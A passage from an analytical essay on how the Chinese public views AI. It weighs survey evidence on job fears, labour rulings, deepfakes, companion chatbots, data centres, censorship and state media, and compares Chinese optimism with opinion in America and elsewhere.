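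In response to a more direct question about AI and careers in the same survey, over 70% thought AI would have some impact on existing occupations but would also bring opportunities and be favourable overall. About 20% thought it would seriously harm their own career and might replace them. That 20% is a better measure of fear than the 71.59%, but it may be too low, because some people who chose the favourable answer were presumably worried about the "impact" it mentions.

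The most alarming figures come from *AI in the Workplace* (Zhang, 2025), a survey by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing. Of 11,814 respondents, 85.53% worried about being replaced and 67.57% believed they would lose their job to AI within five years. But Zhang recruited them on a survey platform for science and technology workers, who are more exposed than most people, and few of the worried described themselves as extremely anxious. The Straits Times' *Sink or swim* (2026) reports the 85.5% as the share who said they might face unemployment within three years because of AI. The school doesn't describe the result that way, and expecting possible unemployment within three years is a much stronger statement than being worried.

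*Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese* (Wei, 2026), an opinion piece by a former state television correspondent, reports a survey of more than 7,000 people in which concern about AI displacing workers fell from 60.5% to 39.44% in 2025. More people (45.79%) feared that relying too much on AI would weaken their own abilities.

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
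|---|---|---|---|
| University College London, 2026 | People in China | Worry about fewer job openings | Under 10% |
| People's Tribune, April 2025 | 4,273 students and young workers | Expect serious harm to own career | About 20% |
| Survey cited by Wei, 2025 | More than 7,000 people | Concern about AI displacing workers | 39.44% |
| Tencent and Fudan, 2026 | Members of the public | Worry about AI taking one's job | 54.3% |
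| Tencent and Fudan, 2026 | Members of the public | Worry about losing out to someone better at AI | 62.0% |
| People's Tribune, April 2025 | 4,273 students and young workers | Follow the topic of good jobs and AI | 71.59% |
| Tencent Research Institute, September 2025 | More than 3,000 internet users | Worry about skills losing value | Nearly 80% |
| Zhang, 2025 | 11,814 science and technology workers | Worry about being replaced | 85.53% |

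Many people clearly fear for their own jobs, probably about half of those in these surveys. Fear of a general shortage of jobs looks much rarer, though that finding depends heavily on one survey. S&P Global (2026) also found that people in China fear losing jobs to AI, but less intensely than people in India.

Chinese economists worry more about the total number of jobs. Sinification's *China’s AI Jobs Problem*, a review of their writing, reports that many fear a vicious circle in which companies replace workers, households spend less, and weak sales push companies to cut costs again. Several doubt that the state can pay for enough retraining. There is little sign that people outside this expert elite discuss the argument in ordinary conversation.

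### Who is exposed and who is sheltered?

AI software threatens office work first. According to China Daily (2025), researchers at Peking University found that accountants, editors and junior programmers were more exposed to automation, while many manual jobs were less affected. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that job postings in mainland China have fallen since 2018 for the more exposed occupations and grown modestly for the less exposed ones. But ChatGPT came out nearly five years into that period, so AI can't have caused the whole decline.

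Young people who want office jobs are in a particularly bad position. Chinese households spend 17.1% of their income on education, the highest share in the world, and ChinaTalk points out that they expected a good white-collar job in return. Chan and Fu (2026) report in *Workers in China worry over being replaced* that unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who aren't students is about three times the overall urban rate of roughly 5%. Jobs for young people were scarce before chatbots could do office work, and AI threatens to make the shortage worse.

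In the Tencent Research Institute's survey, younger people were more anxious about work. But Zhang found that among technology workers, older and better educated people worried more. The two results may not conflict, because a survey of people who already work in technology leaves out graduates who can't find a first job. Zhang also found that middle earners, mostly office workers, worried more than the rich or the poor, and that managers worried more than their staff.

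Some of the harm people worry about has already happened. Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, told Chan and Fu that his boss had asked whether AI could soon replace people in coding. Two weeks later the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, says pay in the industry is less than half what it was years ago. Du is now helping to train an AI translator, which provides extra work for now.

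Actors in short dramas, which people watch in brief episodes on their phones, have lost work even faster. The number of live-action series fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, as producers turned to AI. The Straits Times retells the story of Chen Yuxi, an actress who cut her fees by a third but found that production teams would offer only half her old daily wage.

Most Chinese workers do jobs that require their physical presence, so they have less reason to feel threatened for now. Mike Zang, a 45-year-old security guard at a Beijing hotel, told The Straits Times that a robot had taken over part of his job, delivering food to guests' rooms. Zang doesn't expect robots to patrol the building or watch the door for another 10 to 20 years, by which time "it wouldn't matter to me any more".

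State employees are sheltered for a different reason. Many do work that AI can already do. A former organiser for the Communist Youth League told ChinaTalk that by the end of 2025 the League was using DeepSeek to write more than 80% of its speeches and meeting summaries. But the best government posts come with *bianzhi*, a state-funded place in an official staffing quota, and are very hard to lose. Some experts estimate that around 50 million people are on some kind of government-funded payroll.

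Bob Chen, an investor who used to do economic research at a state academy, thinks these civil servants do more than write documents. Most of their work is dealing with residents and other agencies, and the civil service still keeps many records on paper for security reasons. But tight budgets have led to fewer new posts and more outsourcing. The job security therefore mainly helps people who already have these jobs, and graduates who want one face more competition.

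### Disputes over jobs and voices

Drivers are the main exception to the rule that manual workers are safe. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, provided about 11 million driverless rides in 2025, up 175% from the year before. ChinaTalk describes scattered protests, "or something at least close to them", by taxi drivers who feared for their livelihood. State media at first compared such opponents to machine-breakers and later softened their tone. The drivers' complaint suggests that manual workers are calm about AI only until it starts doing physical work. China's millions of delivery riders could soon have a similar grievance if delivery robots keep spreading.

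The best-known expression of the fear among office workers is colleague.skill, a program by the software developer Tianyi Zhou. A "skill" is a set of instructions that an AI agent follows to do a particular task. Zhou jokingly promises that the program will "distil" a co-worker into a skill, as AI developers distil each other's models, so that the person keeps delivering value to the company after AI has replaced them.

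ChinaTalk quotes a similar line under its headline: "My 'Skill' is uploaded; my cubicle has been emptied." Memes about replacement have often gone viral in China, and people ChinaTalk interviewed told many stories of bosses who push AI on their staff too eagerly. Memes are poor evidence of how many people are afraid, but this one describes a fairly specific fear, that workers who write down what they know may be supplying the material for their own replacement, much as Du is doing with translation.

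Voice actors have objected to something similar. In March 2026 several well-known ones publicly protested that companies were collecting recordings of their voices without permission, using them to train AI and selling the results. They wanted control over how their voices were used, a narrower demand than stopping AI. The Beijing Internet Court had already ruled in 2024 that using a person's recognisable voice for AI speech without specific consent can violate that person's rights. A well-known actor later won a similar case there over a short drama that had used AI to put the actor's face on somebody else. But a court can only act after someone has noticed the copy and sued, and Chinese performers have no industry-wide contract like the one in Hollywood.

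The most important case so far concerned a 35-year-old project manager in Hangzhou who did quality inspection for a financial technology company. The company said AI could take over his work and moved him to a lower post, cutting his pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month (about $3,700 to $2,200). When he refused, the company dismissed him. He won in arbitration and then in two courts, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case on 30 April 2026. The company had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan, or over ten months of his old salary.

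The ruling means an employer can't lawfully dismiss someone merely because AI would do the job more cheaply. A Beijing labour arbitration panel had reached the same conclusion in December. Chinese law requires employers to justify a dismissal, whereas most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason. Xu Zilin, an assistant judge at the Hangzhou court, said companies can still adopt new technology but can't make workers bear all the cost. He suggested retraining them, finding them other work or negotiating a reasonable change in pay.

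The ruling helps far fewer people than its publicity might suggest. In China, unlike in the United States, one judgment doesn't automatically bind later courts, though the authorities can make a case a model for others. The ruling also protects only people with an employment contract. A freelance translator whose rates fall by half has nobody to sue, and neither does an actress who stops getting bookings. Graduates, who have the most cause for concern, can't challenge a company for not advertising a job.

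### Fakes, companions and children

Swindlers can use the techniques that copy voice actors to imitate a relative's voice or face and ask for money. Complaints about fakes range from fraud to sexual images, such as the deepfakes that a Chinese feminist group had tried to report. In People's Tribune's survey, 62.07% of young respondents included digital ethics and privacy among the ten topics they followed most, only 12 points above the average for the topics listed.

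AI companions are chatbots that play a friend or lover. They became a public issue after bots on the platform Dream Island produced sexualised content harmful to minors, and the Shanghai authorities ordered the company to fix the problem. Rules issued in 2026 now limit how minors may interact with AI companions. The case shows what regulators objected to, but not how many parents were already worried.

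A milder worry about children is that AI will do their thinking for them. Weibo users raised it soon after ChatGPT came out, and it resembles the top worry in the survey Wei cites, that AI will weaken people's abilities. Wei's four-year-old son asks Doubao about black holes. Wei limits his use and stops videos that look inaccurate. Parents who do this are worried enough to supervise, but they still want their children to learn to use AI.

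### Why do data centres cause so little anger?

People in China rarely complain about data centres, even about their water use or their effect on the local environment. In the United States, opposition to data centres grew stronger in many communities during 2026 and came from both parties.

The student who did fieldwork in Guizhou found that people there had little reason to object to data centres or to be proud of them. Temporary workers build them, outsiders get the technical jobs, and young locals still leave the province to find work. Many residents knew nobody in the industry. When the student asked how the industry had changed their lives, people usually thought for a few seconds, then mentioned the Big Data Expo, a provincial holiday in August when schools close and families visit technology exhibitions. One taxi driver thought it was good for children to learn about technology.

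Chinese land law also gives objectors very little power. The state owns urban land, and residents hold only the right to use it for a limited time. Villages own rural land collectively. A village could in theory lease a site to a data-centre company and divide the rent among its members, who would then have a reason to welcome the project. In practice, village heads often make such deals without real consent from the community.

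An American homeowner can refuse to sell, go to court or organise the neighbours. Cornell sociologist Eli Friedman told ChinaTalk that in a Chinese village, the collective decision overrides the rights of whoever lives next door. Environmental review is also weaker in China.

Indifference seems to be a bigger reason for the silence than weak rights, at least in Guizhou. People who felt unable to stop the buildings would probably still grumble in private, but the Guizhou conversations contained hardly any grumbling. Many Chinese city-dwellers have also spent their lives near dull or polluting factories, and a data centre may not seem any worse to them. However, one student did the interviews in a single province, and people who live right beside a large site might answer differently.

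The difference in scale also explains part of the contrast, but probably less than counts of data centers suggest. Those counts come from a directory of entries submitted by operators, which probably misses many Chinese sites. The American lead is smaller when measured by electricity and computing capacity.

### Which worries do the two publics share?

The clearest worry is work. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports widespread pessimism about jobs and economic inequality in a survey of 37 countries. In the United States, young adults have become steadily more wary of AI and more of them expect it to take jobs, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

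Wei argues that young Americans nevertheless feel more threatened than young Chinese. In a 2025 Harvard poll, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, and Gallup found that 48% of the youngest American workers thought its risks at work outweighed its benefits. These figures are much higher than the 20% in People's Tribune's survey who expected serious harm to their careers, but lower than Tencent's 80%. Wei may still be right, since the general polls show a large difference in mood, but the polls about work are inconclusive.

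Many people in both China and the West seem to worry more about the wider job market or the economy than about themselves. The Ipsos poll found this pattern in China, and King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found a similar one among Britons polled in April 2026. According to the university's summary, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*, 55% of workers weren't worried about AI replacing their own job, but 65% of the public expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Some Chinese workers also expect AI to widen inequality. Shi Zhengdong, a doctoral student in Nanjing, told The Straits Times that people who are already well off would get further ahead.

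It isn't clear whether using AI makes people more or less worried. In the Tencent and Fudan survey, skilled users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an anxiety index, but also 20.3 points higher on confidence that they could adapt. But Zhang found fewer mental health problems among frequent users. Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears found that heavy users of AI worried about it less, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Perhaps skilled workers in China see more clearly which tasks AI can take over, while people who use it often for small jobs mostly notice the time they save.

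People in both China and the United States also worry about deepfakes and AI's effect on relationships. In *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, Qian writes that Americans fear job losses most, and that their other main fears include disinformation, deepfakes, AI companions and data centres. All of these except data centres have also worried the Chinese public, and Chinese regulators have acted on AI companions.

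The lists differ most on politics. In the Chapman survey, AI "harming the political process" was Americans' third greatest fear of any kind, well ahead of AI replacing people at work. The Chinese polls on AI and work contain nothing similar, and pollsters there would find it difficult to ask about. In China, the fear of AI in politics comes from the state, as in the essay by the minister of state security.

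## How do state media and censorship shape what is said?

The Chinese state promotes AI in its media and censors some criticism, especially of its own policies. Many complaints about lost jobs, scams and bad products still stay online. Organising opposition is much harder, because the state bans independent unions and has crushed most independent campaign groups. State control therefore explains the lack of a protest movement better than it explains why so many people in China like AI.

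### Promotion

State media mostly present AI as a sign of national progress, and they have become better at making this message entertaining. Students and junior officials used to complain that party study materials were dry. As young people turned away from such language, the authorities began using rap, pop stars and internet humour, according to The Star's *China's state media turns to social media and AI* (2026).

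State media remade Pu Shu's 1999 song "New Boy" as "New Bot" to suggest that AI and robots would bring hope like that in the original. Microsoft had hired Pu in 1998 to promote the Chinese version of Windows 98, and "New Boy" mentions the software in its chorus and promises a future without suffering. It became an anthem for young people who were doing well out of the new economy. On 31 December 2025 the state broadcaster's New Year gala included a performance of "New Bot" in Shanghai, with humanoid robots that did backflips, danced and played the drums, according to CCTV+'s *Humanoid robots shine at CMG's New Year Gala* (2026).

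In February robots from the Hangzhou company Unitree performed martial arts at the Spring Festival Gala, a year after a rather stiff dance routine. Xinhua calls the gala the most-watched television event in the world. Its *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) describes the robots as a "vivid symbol" of China's progress towards a "tech-driven future".

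"New Bot" didn't become a hit. Qian writes in Asterisk that people kept listening to the 1999 original and left comments lamenting that such an optimistic era would never come again. People who seek out an old song are likely to be nostalgic anyway, so their comments are weak evidence of how the public feels about AI. But the remake's failure suggests that state media can give a message a huge audience without making it popular.

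The official message also contains a warning. It presents technological change as inevitable and urges people to "seize the new opportunities". In 2019 a leading state newspaper warned that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye". Someone who takes this seriously may be keen to learn about AI and afraid of what will happen if they don't. State media may therefore have encouraged both enthusiasm and the fear of missing out.

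State media also publish cautionary tales. What's on Weibo, a site that follows Chinese social media, describes a 67-year-old farmer in Anhui who asked a chatbot which pesticides to use and lost 25 acres of crops. State media publicised the story as a warning to older people. Its lesson, that users should be careful, is compatible with a policy of spreading AI as widely as possible.

### Removal

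Platforms do much of the censoring themselves, some of it automatically, because regulators can punish them for what their users post. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about a remark by Xi Jinping about immortality. The message appeared in the desktop version of the app but vanished from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it. Jokes about Xi are far more sensitive than complaints about chatbots, and the many negative Weibo posts about ChatGPT show that platforms don't block criticism of AI in general.

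A platform can also leave a post online but show it to few people. Since 2022, rules have required recommendation algorithms to "actively spread positive energy", according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Similar rules require chatbots to uphold "socialist core values". This limits what people can learn about politics from Doubao or DeepSeek, but it doesn't stop them from complaining about either chatbot.

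Several removals did concern AI:

- Crashes involving self-driving cars attracted a lot of attention online before censors removed posts about them, according to the New York Times report in The Star.
- Censors removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world. They also removed articles warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, reports these cases.
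- The writer of an essay that introduced the American backlash against AI to Chinese readers says that domestic platforms received orders to take it down.
- Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later warned that a national internet ID system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her.

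In three of these cases, the offence was questioning government policy, not criticising AI itself. Someone who wants China to allow foreign AI tools is probably keen on AI. The "AI island" articles objected to isolation rather than to the technology, and Lao criticised state surveillance.

The other removals come closer to censoring criticism of AI. The posts about self-driving car crashes matter most for public opinion, because they concerned the safety of a product that people encounter on the street. Someone who never sees such posts may sincerely tell a pollster that self-driving cars seem safe. The essay on the American backlash would have shown readers how people elsewhere organise against AI, which may be why the authorities objected to it.

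It is hard to tell how common such deletions are. Yaqiu Wang doesn't say how many articles disappeared, and there seems to be no other account of the "AI island" deletions. Censorship is also hard to detect, so a short list of known cases could mean that deletion is rare or that few people noticed it.

### Did the 2025 campaign against pessimism cover AI?

On 22 September 2025 China's internet regulator began a two-month campaign against content that incites hostility or spreads gloom. The official description doesn't mention criticism of AI, although the campaign sounds as if it would have silenced people who were pessimistic about AI. Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* mentions AI only as a tool that people might use to make violent images.

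Two of the campaign's targets could still have affected talk about AI and work. One was fake experts who spread anxiety about jobs to sell courses. The other was "excessive" pessimism, including claims that "hard work is useless" and self-deprecating memes. A strict censor could easily have applied that rule to jokes about workers who train their own AI replacements. But according to ChinaTalk, memes about replacement often went viral in the first half of 2026, so the campaign can't have had much lasting effect on them.

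The best-known people to lose their accounts weren't critics of AI. Within a week, platforms banned four influencers who each had tens of millions of followers. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) describes them:

- Hu Chenfeng divided consumers into well-off "Apple people" and struggling "Android people".
- Zhang Xuefeng, an education consultant, sold a 17,999-yuan university admissions service and dismissed physics and chemistry as poor routes to a job.
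- Lan Zhanfei broadcast his travels around the world.
- Fangzhang was known for picking fights with other influencers.

Platforms had already removed several bloggers who showed how to live cheaply without a regular job, a way of life known as "lying flat".

The campaign probably affected talk about AI indirectly. Official youth unemployment had reached 18.9% that August, the highest since the government changed its method of counting in 2023. Shijie Wang (2025) argues in *Beijing’s War on ‘Negative Energy’* that the regulator was redefining frustration over unemployment as a threat to national security. Work is the main worry about AI in China, so limits on discussing unemployment also limit discussion of AI's part in it.

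This was also just one of many such campaigns, and China Media Project lists a separate one from 2025 on AI technology.

Journalists have had some room to criticise AI. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* says Chinese outlets have published dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work, and looks at 23 influential ones that came out on WeChat between 2019 and 2023.

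### No independent organisers

Deleting a post silences one person for a while. China also bans independent organisations, which prevents people with the same complaint from acting together. Workers in Shenzhen tried to form an independent union in 2018, and the government jailed some of them in the crackdown that followed. That dispute wasn't about AI, but anyone who now wants to organise translators or taxi drivers against AI has reason to fear the same treatment.

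The official union federation offers a limited substitute. Its newspaper, Workers' Daily, ran a four-part series on protecting workers' rights as AI spreads. The federation's app includes an AI legal assistant trained on thousands of labour-law documents and disputes. These may help a worker who has just been dismissed, but the federation must support the government's policy of adopting AI, so it can't lead a campaign against it.

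China also lacks other kinds of organisers. American parents have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots contributed to their children's suicides, and digital rights groups campaign against AI surveillance. Yaqiu Wang argues that Chinese users can complain about similar problems but have no independent lawyers, parents' groups or environmental organisations to take up their complaints. Since Xi came to power in 2012, the government has imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists.

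AI itself may make organising harder. Activists have to find each other, communicate and meet, and facial recognition and automated monitoring make it easier for the state to see them doing so.

Wang also describes a man who was questioned by police after dressing as a surveillance camera for Halloween in Shanghai in 2023. The following year, the authorities confined the festivities to designated venues. Wang suggests that if people can't mock surveillance with a costume, openly opposing AI would be very difficult. The comparison goes a little too far, because mocking the security state is riskier than complaining about a chatbot. Taxi drivers did hold scattered protests against robotaxis, though these didn't become a lasting campaign.

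### Cautious founders

Chinese founders, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, rarely talk in public about how AI will change society. In the US, Elon Musk has predicted that AI will make work optional, and OpenAI has published proposals for reorganising the economy. Wang Xingxing, the head of Unitree, says he builds humanoid robots because it makes money. The technology writer Afra Wang, quoted by Yaqiu Wang, says that in China companies build AI and the state decides what it is for.

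Yaqiu Wang attributes this caution to experience. The best-known case is Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who criticised financial regulators and then largely disappeared from public view for about five years. More recently, the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, and then blocked the deal.

Ma got into trouble for criticising regulators, and the Manus executives for a sale to a foreign company, so neither case was about opinions on AI. Founders may well have concluded that it is safest to keep quiet about politics in general, but no one seems to have documented a case in which the state punished a founder for talking about AI's dangers or its place in society. Fierce competition is another reason for them to talk about products.

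They aren't completely silent, either. In August 2025 Wang Xingxing told reporters he would favour taxing what robots produce. He imagined a company getting permission to farm wasteland with robots and giving the state a share of the harvest. Cai Lei, a former vice president of the online retailer JD.com, has argued against such a tax because it would take resources from the companies leading China's technological competition with other countries. This public disagreement about who should benefit from automation was fairly safe, since Wang was proposing to give the government more money.

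Founders' silence probably affects the debate about catastrophe more than the debate about work. Warnings of catastrophe depend more on well-known founders for publicity, whereas workers can describe losing their jobs themselves.

### Which complaints get an answer?

The state sometimes changes its position when people complain. When drivers first objected to robotaxis, Xinhua said that people who saw self-driving cars as a monstrous threat were like the sock knitters who smashed knitting machines, a reference to the Luddites of early nineteenth-century England. The comparison implies that opposing new technology is backward and useless.

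As the frustration continued, state-affiliated media increasingly treated fear of automation as a legitimate problem for the government to solve. The party line now seems to be that companies should adopt AI but also retrain workers and keep them on for as long as possible. In January 2026 the state news agency said the government would soon publish a plan to deal with AI's effect on employment.

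State media changed their tone about AI companions in a similar way. Around 2024 or 2025, they said the industry was entering a "golden period" and might help care for the elderly. After the Dream Island scandal and similar cases made the risks hard to ignore, they began to stress child protection.

ChinaTalk describes this as a slow exchange between society and the party-state. Complaints reach officials, then courts and regulators test a response, and state media explain the new line. It is hard to prove that public anger caused the changes, because officials have their own reasons to worry about unemployment. But the changes suggest that some complaints about AI can be useful to the authorities.

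Courts help shape public discussion by choosing which rulings to publicise. The Hangzhou ruling on the dismissed quality inspector and the earlier Beijing arbitration case were each officially labelled a "representative case". Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ChinaTalk that prosecutors, police and courts all have a duty to look for a case's "educational value" to the public. Party committees supervise the courts, and senior party members can review decisions in sensitive cases.

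The state can also hide rulings. Over three months in early 2021, more than 11 million cases disappeared from the public database of court judgments, including some on subjects the leadership considered sensitive. A worker who loses a similar case may therefore get no publicity. The two famous rulings are good evidence of how the authorities want employers to behave, but not of how often workers win.

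### What have researchers measured?

Individual cases can't show how much state media affect opinion in general. Three studies have examined this more systematically, but all or nearly all of the evidence in each predates ChatGPT.

The first study compared People's Daily Online with WeChat, using 140,000 articles about AI published between 2015 and 2018. The researchers used software to group the articles into topics by the words they contained, and compared how many positive and negative words appeared in each source. The two sources were similar, although the researchers had expected WeChat to challenge the official view. Both gave most attention to technology companies and government agencies, stressed AI's economic potential, and contained little criticism.

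This similarity doesn't prove that writers on WeChat were copying People's Daily or afraid to disagree with it. The study used articles from public accounts, many of which belong to companies or professional publishers with their own reasons to promote AI. It didn't cover private chats, where people might have been more critical. It would also miss any article that censors deleted before the researchers collected their data.

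The second study is *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, which covered 753,807 tweets from the United States and 199,089 Weibo posts. These were about programs such as Siri, Alexa and Microsoft's Xiaoice, and dated from July 2017 to January 2023, so only the last two months came after ChatGPT's release. Software grouped the posts into topics, which the researchers then sorted by hand into broader themes:

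| Share of posts that fitted a topic | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Personal use and experience | 65.1% | 62.0% |
| Industry and applications | 24.3% | 21.4% |
| Technical matters | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Social and cultural events and issues | 0.4% | 11.1% |
| Politics | 2.2% | None |

Censorship may well explain the complete lack of political topics in China. But most of the American political posts weren't about AI policy. People were, for example, asking Siri who the biggest liar was and posting the answer to make fun of a politician. A Chinese user could hardly do that with Xi. The missing posts therefore show that Chinese users can't easily mock their leaders, but they don't show that Chinese users can't criticise AI.

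Chinese users posted relatively more than Americans about legal and ethical issues, a small category within the social and cultural theme that included privacy, lawsuits and AI rebellion. It made up 1.4% of the Chinese posts and 0.05% of the American ones. These shares are tiny, but they don't suggest that censors had made such subjects impossible to discuss.

The researchers also measured tone by how closely the names of these programs were associated with positive and negative words. On a scale from −2 to +2, the score was 0.265 in China and 0.024 in the United States, so Chinese posts were somewhat more positive. But they associated the programs less with competence, scoring −0.072 compared with 1.229 for the American posts. If people were merely repeating official enthusiasm, they would probably have made the technology sound more capable.

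Only about half of the study's tweets and 38% of its Weibo posts fitted a topic, so "none" means that no political topic was large or distinct enough to appear. The study covered one platform per country and didn't separate ordinary users from companies and the press. The researchers acknowledge that censorship and self-censorship may have affected the Chinese posts.

The third study, an online survey by Cui and Wu, comes closest to measuring how the media affect individuals. Respondents in China reported how often they used media, how they rated AI's benefits and risks, how much they thought they knew about it and how relevant it was to them. According to the summary in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), they generally thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Media use was related to how they saw the benefits but not the risks. Brauner and colleagues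 suggest this may be because state-controlled media show AI in a positive light.

The survey can't show whether reading about AI led people to like it or people who already liked AI read more about it. It also found that the media had less influence on people to whom AI was personally relevant, who tended to be more critical. About half the population now uses generative AI, so state media may have less influence on opinions of it today than when Cui and Wu did their survey.

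Other evidence suggests that Chinese media may make people more hopeful about AI without making them much less worried. Brauner and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which Chinese respondents accepted AI more readily than Germans did but weren't clearly less afraid of it. In the Ipsos poll, the gap between China and the United States was about twice as wide on excitement as on nervousness. The Melbourne survey fits less well, because its Chinese respondents rated AI's risks fairly low. None of these comparisons can separate the effect of the media from other differences between the countries.

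### "Control, not consent"?

Yaqiu Wang thinks the lack of visible resistance to AI in China "hardly reflects genuine public consensus", and attributes the quiet debate to state control. The state decides what AI is for and how far people can discuss it, censors some criticism, and has broken up the groups that might organise opposition. Wang accepts that people can discuss scams and job losses, especially when they present these as matters of responsible government.

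ChinaTalk argues that "it's not simply authoritarian censoriousness" that makes the Chinese debate different. It points out that most Chinese workers do physical jobs that chatbots don't threaten, and that many people have seen new technology improve their lives. Anxious office workers also tend to compete with each other instead of organising. Selena Guo, a researcher at the advisory firm China Policy, describes people who fear that an employer will hire somebody else who knows how to use OpenClaw, a fear that a freer press wouldn't remove.

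The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Some of ChinaTalk's other reasons, such as weak property rights and state-run unions, are forms of political control, though not censorship. ChinaTalk also reports investor Bob Chen's view that China has convinced its people to see AI as a source of pride, and says effective propaganda has helped.

Wang is most convincing about organised resistance to AI. Many people in China worry about losing work to AI, and in a freer country some of them would probably have formed a campaign by now. The state's treatment of independent unions is enough to explain why they haven't. Chinese negotiators can therefore present a more unified position than the public holds, and Wang is right to warn American officials against treating Beijing's priorities as the full range of Chinese concerns.

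The argument is weaker as an explanation of what people think. Censors didn't stop users from attacking Doubao's fees or complaining about ChatGPT in schools. In Guizhou, people were indifferent to data centres even when talking to a student, where no platform could delete what they said. People in India and South Korea are also excited about AI, though neither country has a Chinese-style censorship system. If China lifted its controls, there would probably be more protest and bad news about AI, but many people would still find the tools useful.

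State control can also make people more willing to accept AI. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they were comfortable with AI toys and educational tools because they believed the government wouldn't let the models produce anything harmful. The Dream Island case shows that this confidence can be misplaced. But the authorities eventually stepped in, which may have made such parents trust them more.

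## Why does the tone differ?

State control helps explain why people in China don't organise against AI, but not why so many of them like it. Some writers point to useful, free products, or to decades in which technology made life better. Others stress national pride, trust in the government, the fear of being left behind, or Chinese culture. These explanations make different predictions about who likes AI and where, so polls can test most of them, at least roughly.

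### People in other countries like AI too

China's optimism about AI isn't unusual outside the West. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, 80% of people in India, 77% in Indonesia and 74% in Thailand agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Their average, 77%, is 39 points above the United States and only 8 below China. So the gap can't be entirely due to something peculiar to China, such as its history, government or science fiction.

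This test has two weaknesses. Ipsos says its Indian respondents are mostly urban and better off, so the country as a whole may be less keen on AI. People in different countries can also reach the same opinion for different reasons. Indians might like it because so many of them work in software, for example, and Chinese people because they are proud of DeepSeek.

Ipsos suggests that AI appeals most to societies that want to change their position. A country that hopes to rise presumably has more to gain from upheaval than one that is already rich. Brauner and colleagues describe a study of more than 10,000 people in eight countries that found a similar pattern in 2021, before ChatGPT. People in India, Brazil and Nigeria were mostly excited about AI, while people in the United States, Canada and Australia were mostly worried.

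South Korea doesn't fit easily, because it is already rich and still keen on AI. The idea is also hard to test until someone measures the wish to rise separately from enthusiasm for AI.

Edelman (2026) questioned about 1,200 people in each of 28 countries in autumn 2025 for its annual survey of trust. Two of the survey's questions help test the explanations based on growth and on trust in the state.

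| Country | AI has more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | Trust the government (Edelman) | Next generation will be better off (Edelman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | 86% | 56% |
| India | 80% | 75% | 53% |
| Indonesia | 77% | 68% | 56% |
| Thailand | 74% | 57% | 36% |
| United States | 38% | 39% | 21% |

### Useful, free and everywhere

The simplest explanation is that people in China like AI because it already helps them. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, takes this view in The Star. Driverless taxis run in more than a dozen Chinese cities, and robots move around hotels and restaurants. A map app suggests where to eat, a shopping app helps someone choose between two pairs of shoes, and medical chatbots save some patients a long queue at the hospital. Companies compete so hard that they have given away money and even luxury cars to get people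 to download their apps.

Free chatbots are not the main cause, because most of the gap between Chinese and American opinion existed before they did. According to Qian, Stanford's latest AI Index reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see more good than harm in AI. That is nine points higher than in the 2022 Ipsos survey, so the share was already above 76% before ChatGPT came out. The American figure in 2022 was 35%. However, people in China were already using AI that year for things like face recognition and video recommendations.

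Using AI also hasn't affected opinion in the same way everywhere. More than half of Americans now use AI every week, but their opinion of it has hardly changed since 2022, while the French and Germans have come to view it more favourably. Some Americans also see AI mainly as a data centre planned near their home, which is unlikely to improve their opinion of it.

Bai adds that dangers such as unemployment and inequality still feel remote in China. The technology writer Selina Xu had a similar impression on a visit in 2026, described in The Ideas Letter's *The People’s Republic of Techno-Optimists*. China seemed to her about a year behind the United States in technology and hype, and AGI didn't feel close to most people. This may be partly because Chinese companies have less computing power. Xu wonders whether the mood will last another year or two if technology companies begin mass layoffs.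 If she is right, the tone differs partly because China is at an earlier stage.

### Decades of growth

The technology writer Afra Wang explains the optimism through her grandmother's life. Her grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock so her children would get to school on time. She now has a Xiaomi phone and an online shopping habit, and delivery drones fly past her flat. In a newsletter quoted by The Star, Wang writes that to someone with that experience, AI looks like "the next turn of a wheel that has only ever spun forward". Wang also says that people in China still see technology as a way to move up in life.

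The changes have been fast. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres in 2025, according to Qian's essay in Asterisk. The European Union had 8,500 kilometres in 2023. Many Chinese people went from cash to paying by phone without ever owning a bank card.

If this history explains the optimism, older people, who have seen the most change, should be keener on technology than the young. In *Across Generations in the Tech Race*, a paper for a research institute in Singapore, Shan and Chua (2025) used international survey data and found that younger people in mainland China were less likely than older ones to see science and technology as a source of opportunity and personal improvement. They cite earlier work showing that societies tend to embrace technology early in their development and think harder about its risks once they are richer.

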